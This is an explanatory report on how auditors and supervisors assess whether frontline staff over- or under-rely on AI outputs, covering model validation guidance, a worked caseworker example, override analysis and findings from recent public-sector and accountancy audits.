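# How auditors assess frontline staff reliance on AI outputs in organisations

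## The model, the member of staff and the decision

Many organisations give frontline staff the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use when deciding individual cases. These staff include benefits caseworkers, clinicians, insurance claims reviewers and police officers. The output may be a score, label, recommendation, summary or draft. The staff member makes the final decision, at least formally. Reliance is the extent to which that decision follows the output because of the output. An audit is an independent examination of practice against stated criteria, based on evidence the auditor gathers. An audit of reliance examines what particular staff do with the outputs they receive.

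Organisations more often check the model and its governance than how staff rely on its outputs. In model validation, experts test whether the model performs as expected for its intended use, while auditors examine how the organisation governs it. Both checks can produce good results in an office where one caseworker approves every recommendation and another rejects recommendations that are mostly good.

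### One case, from input to outcome

Universal Credit advances show where a member of staff fits between a model and a decision. Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and claimants can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses requests for fraud risk before DWP pays any money.

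The model's input is the data on the claim, and its output is the risk assessment. A request that the model rates as high risk goes to an employee, who reviews all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the request. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) calls this step "the ultimate safeguard". The outcome of that decision is whether the claimant, honest or dishonest, gets the money.

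Something different can go wrong at each link. The claim data may contain a mistake. The model may rate an honest request as high risk, or miss a dishonest one. The employee may decline an honest request because it arrived as a referral, or clear a dishonest one that the model had flagged. The outcome may also stay hidden, because if an honest claimant gets no advance and does not complain, the error may not appear in the department's figures.

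As a precaution, DWP does not show employees the risk rating or disclose that the model made the referral, and it mixes high-risk referrals with requests from a control group. This leaves employees with much less to defer to, although those who know what the queue is for may still lean towards refusal. The influence on staff is more obvious where a score or recommendation appears on screen beside the case file.

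### Who checks which link

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, divides the work of checking in its Three Lines Model. A version dated 8 July 2026, listed in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, replaces the earlier paper on the model. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision kept the core structure. Operational management owns the risk and runs the controls. A control is any step meant to prevent or detect error, such as a required human review. Specialist risk functions advise, monitor and challenge management. Internal audit gives the board independent assurance and takes no management decisions. In the earlier paper, the IIA noted that the specialist functions are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to.

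The validation team covers the part of the chain from input to output. Frontline managers cover the part from output to decision, because they supervise the people who make the decision. Internal audit examines whether both groups did their part. For large banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives internal audit the task of judging whether model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether the bank carries out its policies. It does not generally expect internal audit to repeat the validation. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply or misuse it. That risk arises between output and decision, where a second validation or a check on policies would measure little.

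Outside bodies usually review last, and they often build on what the organisation has already produced. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, puts the savings from the advances model at an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022 and discusses the department's own fairness analysis. IMA (2026), a decision by the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK under the withdrawal agreements, draws on DWP's fairness assessment, the National Audit Office and a report from the Information Commissioner's Office. Sharing assurance like this is normal and saves effort, but a link that nobody measured at the start remains unmeasured when later reviews rely on the same evidence.

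*When Computer Says No* (Clapton, 2024), an essay on blind faith in computer systems, lists eight assurance techniques from UK government guidance, including bias audits, compliance audits, performance testing and formal verification. They mostly test the system or the organisation's adherence to rules. Certification can extend to an individual, but against a general standard of quality or performance. As Clapton describes them, none of the eight requires anyone to examine what a member of staff did with a particular output. That check falls to the line manager, who may have no stronger evidence than an attestation, a recorded statement by the member of staff that they did the review.

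### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis's (2026) review of 22 empirical papers, both make this distinction. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) report cases from the literature of officials who used an algorithm despite misgivings, and of others who trusted one but did not use it.

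Even where attitude and behaviour are related, the link is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with the advice. A staff survey about confidence in the system would probably be a poor guide to what any one respondent does on a given day.

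Over-reliance means following an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. All three terms depend on whether the output was right, so nobody can apply them to a decision without knowing what the right answer was.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Clapton uses a more specific definition from the engineer M. L. Cummings, in which people disregard contradictory information, or do not search for it, once they have accepted the computer's solution as correct. Zerilli and colleagues report that the problem seems to grow as automation improves, and that it affects experts as much as novices. They also describe officials who follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected, which is a different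 bias with a similar result.

Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A caseworker with forty files to close by five o'clock may approve wrong outputs without having any special faith in machines. Finding over-reliance therefore does not prove automation bias, and an excessive workload needs a different remedy from misplaced deference.

For public bodies, this is also a legal matter. UK administrative law requires officials with discretion to consider the individual case, and Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches this principle. On that view, an official who uncritically follows an output could act unlawfully even if the output is correct.

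Auditors also cannot infer reliance from agreement alone. A caseworker may read a file, conclude that the claim should fail, and only then see that the system recommends refusal. The decision matches the output but was not caused by it. Raees and Papangelis make this point against studies that count only how often people and the AI agree, since the AI may have influenced the person or the two may have reached the same view separately. Most of the studies they reviewed address this by having participants decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Where staff see the output from the start, the file records only the final decision, so it does not show whether they relied on the output or simply agreed with it.

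### Three caseworkers and one model

Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Three caseworkers each decide the same 1,000 cases. An override is a recorded decision that departs from the system's output. Caseworker A accepts every recommendation. Caseworker B overrides 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. Caseworker C overrides 15 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision.

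| Caseworker | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Override rate | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 900 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 915 |
| C | 15 | 90 | 10.5% | 825 |

The validation report correctly gives the model's accuracy as 90% for all three caseworkers, because accuracy is measured on the outputs and all three received the same ones. The override rate distinguishes A from the other two but does not distinguish B from C, even though B makes 90 more right decisions than C.

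The gap could have been wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the general point with an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Every final decision is right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but only 33.3% are right if they override it only when it is right. By the same reasoning, B and C, with 105 overrides each and a model that is 90% accurate, could each have made anywhere from 795 to 995 right decisions.

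C rejects 15% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, which shows a slight ability to tell them apart, but C would have done better to accept everything. The model gives nine right outputs for every wrong one, so a caseworker does better than accepting everything only by rejecting wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate of right ones. B rejects them at twelve times the rate (60% against 5%), and C at one and a half times. The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, and at 99% accuracy it would have to exceed 99.

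This does not make A a good reviewer, because all of A's 900 right decisions come from the model. If the model deteriorated until 300 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, A would make 700 right decisions, while B, rejecting wrong and right outputs at the same rates as before, would make 845. An organisation that employs a person as a safeguard presumably wants protection against this kind of deterioration.

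Simple tests for excessive acceptance do not flag C either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) sets out three. Under the first, acceptance may be excessive if its rate exceeds the system's accuracy. A fails this test, while B and C, who each accept 89.5% of outputs, just pass. Under the second, acceptance may be excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which none of the three caseworkers does. The third compares wrong suggestions accepted by people who would have been right on their own with right suggestions accepted by people who would at first have been wrong. It cannot be applied here because the table does not show what anyone would have decided alone.

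B discriminates between outputs, which C mostly fails to do, and researchers increasingly treat this ability as a separate quantity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It distinguishes losses caused by following recommendations too often or too seldom from those caused by failing to tell cases apart. Formulas vary between authors, and some include discrimination in reliance itself. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separation matters. Plain-language explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people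 tell right advice from wrong, since the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

The example makes the auditor's job easier by specifying which 100 outputs were wrong. In live work, somebody has to work that out, which often happens long after the decision and sometimes doesn't happen at all.

An organisation in this position has to answer three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is whether the model is good. At 90% it may well be, depending on the task. The second is whether a human review is in place. On paper it is, since each caseworker recorded a decision in every case. In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, a DWP spokesperson defends the advances model on both these grounds, calling it "three times better at identifying fraud risk" and saying that "real people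 always make the final call". The third is whether the individual caseworker tells good outputs from bad. B does, C barely does, and A shows no sign of trying.

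## What model validation tests

The validation team assesses whether the model is good. Its work is easiest to follow in banking, where supervisors publish guidance on how to do it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve letter number SR 11-7, with SR 26-2.

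SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies expect validators to assess a model's reliability and limits. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

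### The three components

The agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default within twelve months, and a loan officer sees the estimate before deciding.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator starts with the developers' file, which covers the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the results of tests during development. For the loan model, the validator might ask whether data from years of low unemployment can support estimates for a recession. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which indicate what drives an output. The 2011 guidance also describes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and checks that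 the output changes no more than expected. The validator then judges the evidence behind the design and lists the model's limitations. All of this can be finished before any loan officer sees an output.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. One form is back-testing, for which the OCC (2011) specifies outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the validator expects about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of such samples, but defaults tend to cluster in bad years, so a realistic range would be wider. If 260 borrowers defaulted, the validator would look for a cause, and the bank might then adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

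This calculation leaves out the loan officers, although their decisions affect its result. The bank observes repayment only on loans that it granted. If officers turn away the weakest-looking applicants among those with a 4% estimate, the rest might default at 3%, which gives 150 defaults. The model then looks too pessimistic, unless its development data had already gone through a similar filter. The validator has measured the joint effect of the model and the staff, but the available remedies all concern the model. The OCC states that the purpose of back-testing is "to test the model, not individual forecast values", and back-testing does not test individual officers' decisions either.

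SR 26-2 states that outcomes analysis can help evaluate the quality of expert judgement. This refers to judgement used in designing the model, such as a specialist's choice of weight for a factor with little data, and not to the judgement of the officer who reads the estimate.

Ongoing monitoring repeats some of these checks while the model is in use. The validator uses recent data to check whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, data relevance or market conditions. If it doesn't, the bank may rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's outputs. For example, a bank might raise every default estimate in one town after the main employer closes. In the 2011 version, monitoring also had to confirm that the model "is being used and is performing as intended". That wording could cover staff behaviour, but the checks that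 follow mostly concern data feeds, computer code, reports and comparisons with other models, and only a passage on overrides deals with what staff do.

### Where the user appears

Under SR 26-2, users mainly give developers business context and report back once the model is running, though they may also help with testing. The agencies advise that effective use depends on a clear understanding of the model's limitations, and that users benefit from supplementing its output with other analysis. They propose no test of whether a user understands the limitations or does other analysis.

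The agencies warn about the misuse of sound models but give no method for measuring it. Their closest guidance is on extending a model beyond its original purpose, for which they recommend further analysis and a review of controls. Those steps would catch a bank that applied its personal loan model to small businesses, but not a loan officer who uses the estimate for its intended purpose and never opens the applicant's file.

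The agencies use the term "model exposure" for the significance of a model's output to the bank's decisions. In principle this could include how closely staff follow the output, but the agencies suggest measuring it by the size of the portfolio. Two branches with equally large loan books would therefore have the same exposure, even if officers in one almost always followed the model's estimate and officers in the other treated it as one fact among many.

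The 2011 guidance covered people in more detail. FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the agency's adopted copy of the 2011 text, gives several reasons why users may not challenge a model effectively. They may not bother if the model hardly affects their results, or if they expect a change to be expensive or bad for their business line. They are less likely to question an output that favours them, and they may conclude that a model is safe because decisions based on it have turned out well. It adds that users may start to discount the outputs if modellers build in too much caution, which can lead to under-reliance.

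These are plausible accounts of how staff come to rely on a model too much or too little. The agencies used them more narrowly, to advise banks to examine the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from outside the business line as well. A bank that followed this advice would get better feedback on its model, but it still wouldn't know how a particular officer treated a particular estimate. SR 26-2 still encourages banks to involve users but omits the reasons for doubting what they report.

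The 2011 guidance also required validators to check that a model's reports were accurate, complete and informative, and that they indicated the model's performance and limitations. This check can establish that a caution appears beside the loan estimate, but auditors need evidence about the officer to determine whether the officer reads the caution or changes a decision because of it.

### What the new guidance leaves out

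SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change from practice under the 2011 guidance, which examiners had long treated as if it had the force of law. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

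They also exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks should use their own risk management to decide the controls for such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds. For now, the guidance covers a model that gives an officer a default estimate, but not one that writes a summary of the applicant's file. The officer may have more to check in the summary, since it can omit a fact without any sign that something is missing.

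The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with regulated firms in late 2025, in which several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought its emphasis on how inputs lead to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex models. Several suggested putting more weight on testing and monitoring the outcomes of the wider AI system. If firms counted the staff who act on the outputs as part of that system, such testing would cover reliance, at least as an average across everyone who uses the tool.

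### Overrides as evidence about the model

The 2011 guidance told banks to analyse overrides as part of ongoing monitoring. The agencies observed that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output based on their expert judgement. They took these overrides as a sign that "in some respect, the model is not performing as intended or has limitations". Banks were to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how the overriding decisions performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

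SR 26-2 has no such passage. The word "override" does not appear in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the 2026 text in full. The text does mention overlays, but these are corrections made by the bank, not decisions by its staff in individual cases. A bank can still study overrides as part of monitoring, but it no longer has an explicit instruction to do so and is therefore under less pressure to keep the records.

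Comparing staff overrides with later outcomes is a reasonable way to improve a model. Suppose that loan officers keep overriding the estimates for self-employed applicants, noting each time that the model treats irregular income as a sign of financial trouble. If most of these borrowers repay, the model probably lacks a good measure of income, and the developers can start there. The bank can pool the officers' decisions for this purpose, because they supply information the model lacks and a pattern across many officers reveals more about the model than one officer's habits.

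Pooling also makes the analysis a poor guide to individuals. Caseworkers B and C overrode equally often but with very different skill. Of their 210 combined overrides, 135 replaced a right output with a wrong decision. An analyst who saw only the total would conclude that overriding did more harm than good, and would miss B's useful corrections.

The agencies describe overrides as expert judgement, and so attribute a high override rate to weaknesses in the model. Often that will be correct, but a high rate could also come from staff who dislike the system and reject sound outputs. Tracking the results of overrides helps to separate these explanations, but only where results are available. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays a loan that an officer granted against the model's advice, but it cannot observe repayment on a loan that the officer refused and the model favoured.

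Over-reliance is even harder to find this way, because an officer who accepts a wrong estimate adds nothing to the override log. A low override rate also looks like a sign that the model is performing well, so the analyst would never notice Caseworker A, who accepts everything. To assess individuals, a bank would need records of both accepted and rejected outputs, the name of the person who made each decision, and some way of establishing the right answer. The 2011 guidance required banks to document only overrides, so even a bank that followed it carefully may have no records of accepted outputs.

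### The Bank of England's principles

UK supervisors give users a more definite role. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and designated investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover insurers, so a claims reviewer at an insurance company falls outside it. The regulator's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) marks only one paragraph of SS1/23 as changed in April 2026, the one on firms that newly receive permission to use their own models.

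The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model user as someone who relies on a model's outputs to make business decisions. Firms must document the users of every model and hold them accountable for using it in line with its intended purpose and for considering its known limitations when they use the output. The second duty comes close to appropriate reliance because it concerns what users do with an output, not only what they know about the model.

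Validation under SS1/23 focuses on the model. It consists of an independent review of the model's suitability and conceptual soundness, a check that the firm has implemented it correctly, and continued testing of its performance. Validators need enough standing in the firm to report inappropriate use, but SS1/23 describes no validation test that would show whether a user had considered a limitation in a particular case. A firm could meet the documentation requirement with a list of names, and use an annual attestation from each person on it as evidence that they had met the duty to consider limitations.

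Two other provisions of the UK approach are closer to how staff use models day to day. In its model inventory, a firm should compare each model's intended use with its actual use, which could expose a tool that staff have adopted for the wrong product. Boards should also set measures of how effectively the firm oversees expert judgement. Firms could use either provision as a basis for measuring how much individual staff rely on model outputs, though the authority does not specify how.

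SS1/23 also lists overrides, along with adjustments to the model, as ways to reduce model risk, whereas the old US guidance treated them mainly as a symptom of it. The two views are compatible because a good reviewer's override protects a customer immediately and helps developers see what to fix. Both depend on the reviewer being right, but neither supervisor asks validators to test that.

### A test with users in it

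For medical devices where a mistake in use could cause serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to run a test with users, called human factors validation. Its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), describes the procedure. The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could lead to serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 people from each group of intended users, such as nurses or patients, and gives them training comparable to what real users would get. The participants carry out the critical tasks on the final design under realistic conditions. Observers note errors, near misses and difficulties, and afterwards ask the participants what went wrong. The manufacturer traces each problem to its cause and, where the design is at fault,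 considers whether to change it.

For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, one critical task might be deciding whether a patient needs further tests. If some of the scans used in the exercise have wrong marks, or lack a mark where there is a tumour, observers can see which participants make errors by following the software. That would be direct evidence of over-reliance, which none of the three components of bank validation provides. If every mark is right, a participant who follows them all without looking at the scans will pass.

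Even a demanding test of this kind takes place before the product is on sale, with participants standing in for the eventual users. A hospital that buys the software has its own staff, training, patients and workload. Its radiologists may read scans unobserved at the end of a night shift, and after months of mostly correct marks they may check less carefully than someone new to the software. The hospital may also have changed the threshold at which a mark appears. The manufacturer's results cannot establish how much these differences matter in a particular department.

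The number of participants also limits what the test can show. If one user in ten would make a particular error, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one person who makes it. A group that size is useful for finding design faults, which is the purpose of the test, but it gives a weak estimate of how often users make errors. Even if none of the 15 makes the error, as many as 18% of all users could still make it, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a department of 40 radiologists, that would be about seven people, and the hospital could not identify them from the manufacturer's file.

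## What audits of AI use examine and what recent ones found

Unlike a manufacturer's testers, auditors usually arrive after hospital staff have started using the product on real patients, so they can talk to staff, open their files and watch them work. An audit is therefore a more promising source of evidence about reliance than a validation file, though how much auditors learn depends on what they check and how they gather evidence.

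### How an auditor works

Auditors compare what an organisation does against criteria, which are statements of good practice. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit of the Canadian province's public service, used nine criteria on matters such as strategy, governance, performance indicators, security and training. Senior managers at the ministry responsible accepted them as suitable. None of the criteria covers whether staff copy wrong answers from approved tools. The closest is the one on training, which covers whether staff receive training, not what they do afterwards.

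The auditor then gathers evidence, usually through a mix of four methods. Suppose a clinic requires its doctors to check every AI-drafted note against the consultation before signing it. Inquiry means asking the doctors whether they do this. Inspection means reading the policy, the training records and the signed notes. Observation means sitting with a doctor who is working through a batch of drafts. Reperformance means repeating the check independently, by comparing signed notes with recordings of the consultations and counting the remaining errors.

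Inquiry costs little, but the doctors know what answer the clinic wants. Documents are harder to dispute, though they contain only what somebody chose to record. An auditor who observes a review can confirm that it takes place, but the doctor will probably read more carefully than usual. Reperformance is the best test of whether the review worked, but it is also the most expensive because the auditor needs the recordings and a clinician who can judge the notes.

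Auditors can get different results from interviewing staff and from inspecting records. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported on five of the agency's AI uses. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, programme managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data, but only one of the five uses had documents describing the tests. The teams may well have done the other checks, but nobody outside them could confirm it. Auditors face the same problem when caseworkers say they review every recommendation but the files contain only their decisions.

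### Whether a control is well designed and whether it operates

Auditors assess a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the errors it targets when people carry it out as intended. It operates effectively if people carry it out that way consistently throughout the period under audit.

A benefits office might require a caseworker to review each AI recommendation before deciding. To test the design of this review, an auditor might ask whether the caseworker sees the claimant's evidence or only the AI's output, has the authority to depart from the recommendation, and knows what kinds of error the system makes. The auditor might also check how much time the office allows. Two minutes for a forty-page file is poor design, because even a conscientious caseworker couldn't review it properly in that time.

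To test operation, the auditor might draw 60 decisions at random and check each for evidence of review. If all 60 contain it, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is missing from fewer than 5% of all decisions. This result is useful for assessing the office as a whole, but the evidence is often just a tick or a signature. A decision without one fails, and a decision with one passes even if the recommendation was wrong. The three caseworkers in the earlier example would all pass because they recorded a decision in every case. If 30 caseworkers share the work, the sample also contains only about two decisions from each.

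Buyers of AI systems can get independent evidence on the design and operation of a vendor's controls from a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which is prepared by an outside auditor. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 vendors approved to sell AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations, had supplied no SOC report or equivalent certification. When vendors did supply one, the province's evaluators checked that it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the controls they would expect for AI risks. SOC reports cover the vendor's own controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, so they don't show how doctors, who work for other organisations, use the notes.

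### What frameworks ask about human review

The main audit frameworks treat human review largely as something an organisation should have in place. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks agencies to define procedures for human supervision in its 2021 AI accountability framework. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, requires organisations to document processes for responsible use and to ensure that people use a system as intended. The Institute of Internal Auditors links its AI auditing framework to the Three Lines Model. A white paper on auditing machine learning by public audit institutions from five European countries concentrates on data, model development and the model in production.

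Auditors can check much of this by inspecting documents. The ISO/IEC 42001 requirement on intended use goes beyond documents to what people do. But checking against it, as with the banking guidance on misuse, would not identify staff who rely too heavily on AI while using it for its intended purpose.

US federal agencies must also follow a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for former military personnel, must apply it to clinical AI tools. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), lists the resulting safeguards, which include testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, human oversight,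 and adequate "human training and assessment". An agency could meet this last requirement by testing whether each clinician can spot a wrong output, or by setting a short quiz after an online course.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, looks more closely at how people use outputs. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for accountancy firms whose audit teams use AI, so here the auditors are the frontline staff. The guidance separates the risk that an output is deficient from the risk that someone misuses a sound one. In one example of misuse, a tool checks contracts for leases and correctly summarises the relevant sections, but an auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for other obligations.

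The FRC also warns that automation bias can affect a person's decision whether to let an agentic system continue. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the guidance expects reviewers to be competent enough to identify deficiencies, exercise professional scepticism, and understand the main risks of the particular tool. An article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, quotes a commentator named Clark, who was disappointed that the guidance covers automation bias in a single paragraph on page 35. He thought this was tiny compared with the detail on process and compliance.

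The FRC suggests that less extensive review may be appropriate where a tool has consistently produced good outputs in testing and staff have suitable training. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it needs care where the reviewer is meant to be a safeguard. People tend to defer more to automation as it improves, so if a firm reduces formal review of an accurate tool, the remaining review may weaken too. The firm would need evidence about its reviewers to know whether this had happened.

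### Four recent audits

The Ontario, VA and IRS audits and the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of six large accountancy firms show the results of this approach. The FRC, a regulator, carried out a review rather than a formal audit, but it used similar methods.

| Reviewer | Subject | Main evidence | Information about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | AI strategy, staff use of AI websites and the purchase of AI scribes | Interviews, documents, usage data and checks of AI projects against the province's rules | Websites visited and training completed |
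| VA OIG | Two general-purpose chat tools in clinical work | Interviews with leaders, documents, shared prompts and a search of safety reports | Forum activity and the prompts staff shared |
| FRC | How six firms certify automated tools for use in audits | Written responses, meetings, policy documents and a small sample of tools | The firms' accounts of how they monitored use |
| TIGTA | Five AI uses that help the IRS select its work | Interviews and documentation | Accounts of data checks by managers and data scientists |

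The four reviewers' findings cover the quality of AI outputs, how much AI was used and the records that organisations keep. None of the reviewers compared the outputs that a member of staff received with the decisions that person made.

#### Errors in the outputs

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before doctors could buy them under its arrangement. It gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their software and submitted the resulting notes, which medical professionals compared with the conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario later read the evaluators' comments and found that notes from all 20 approved vendors contained at least one type of inaccuracy.

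Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information or added steps to the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available, compared with 159 for the vendor's presence in Ontario. Because there was no minimum score for accuracy, a vendor could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

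These results show that doctors need to check the notes, but not whether they do. Two simulated consultations are also too few to estimate how often each product makes mistakes in a clinic. In the test, 60% of the systems recorded the wrong drug, which does not mean that 60% of patients' notes contain that error. How many such errors reach a patient's record depends on how often the software makes them in practice and how many the doctor catches, and the Auditor General did not measure either.

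#### How much staff use the tools

The Auditor General of Ontario found that 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the government had approved, accounted for about 6% of use, and other popular generative AI websites accounted for the rest. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed the optional training in responsible use. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but had no controls to monitor what they did there.

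The distinction between approved and unapproved sites matters much more for data security than for reliance, because someone can copy a wrong answer from an approved site just as easily. The Auditor General recommended targets for the use of Copilot Chat, and the ministry has since reported about 23,000 monthly users, a figure the auditors have not verified. Higher use of the secure tool would reduce the risk to personal data but increase the number of decisions that a wrong output could affect, so an organisation with usage targets has more reason to examine what staff do with the answers.

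The FRC found a similar gap at the accountancy firms, none of which formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. The firms generally monitored only their more widely used tools, mainly to count the audit teams using each one, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets. The review covered automated tools in general, few of which used AI at the time. It relied on the firms' responses from 2024, so their monitoring may have improved since.

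A licence count can show that a team opened a tool, but not whether an auditor followed up the unusual transactions it flagged or wrongly assumed that the rest were sound. The FRC encouraged firms to develop measures of the tools' effect on quality. These would be an improvement, but firms would still need individual data to distinguish the effect of the tool from the effect of the team's skill in using it.

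The firms also differed in how they told staff about a tool's limits. All of them tested whether tools worked as intended, but only two explicitly recorded limitations or restrictions on use in their certification templates. Others said they put this information in training and guidance. Either method can work, but only if users take the limits into account.

#### Whether anyone can trace an output

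VA OIG inspectors had trouble finding out where clinicians at the VA had used AI. The department gave staff two chat tools that could handle patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but nobody could measure how widely clinicians used them for patient care. The inspectors therefore turned to indirect evidence. One online forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff had also built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions that users give to a chat tool. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classified 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes.

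The prompts are good evidence of what some staff wanted the tools to do, but weaker evidence of how staff in general use the tools, because people who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues. A prompt also doesn't show what staff did with the answer. One clinician may have rewritten most of it, while another may have pasted all of it into the patient's record.

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a chat tool produces new text instead of finding existing pages. This difference also affects reliance, because someone using a search engine still has to open a page and take something from it, whereas a clinician using a chat tool can put a finished note into a record without reading any source. The department had classed its dedicated AI scribe as high-impact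 and given it extra safeguards. It had not done the same for the chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts were for similar work.

The VA could not identify records that staff had created with AI. Inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. The search could have missed harm involving the tools because the system had no category for AI. The patient safety centre's lead on AI also told VA OIG that a manager might file an incident under its outcome without identifying the tool's part in it. For example, a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note could appear only as a medication error.

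The department now plans to add an AI category and train staff to report such events, with a target date of April 2027. This should reveal some cases of over-reliance that are invisible today. Reports will still depend on someone noticing the error and recognising that AI contributed to it, which is least likely when the clinician accepted the output without checking.

#### What the IRS records covered

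The IRS audit was further removed from staff decisions. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that the five AI uses help the agency select its work, and that two of them had no documented impact assessment. The missing testing documents covered the quality of the models' input data. Complete documents would have given the inspectors more confidence in the outputs, but would not have shown whether tax examiners accepted the models' selections too readily.

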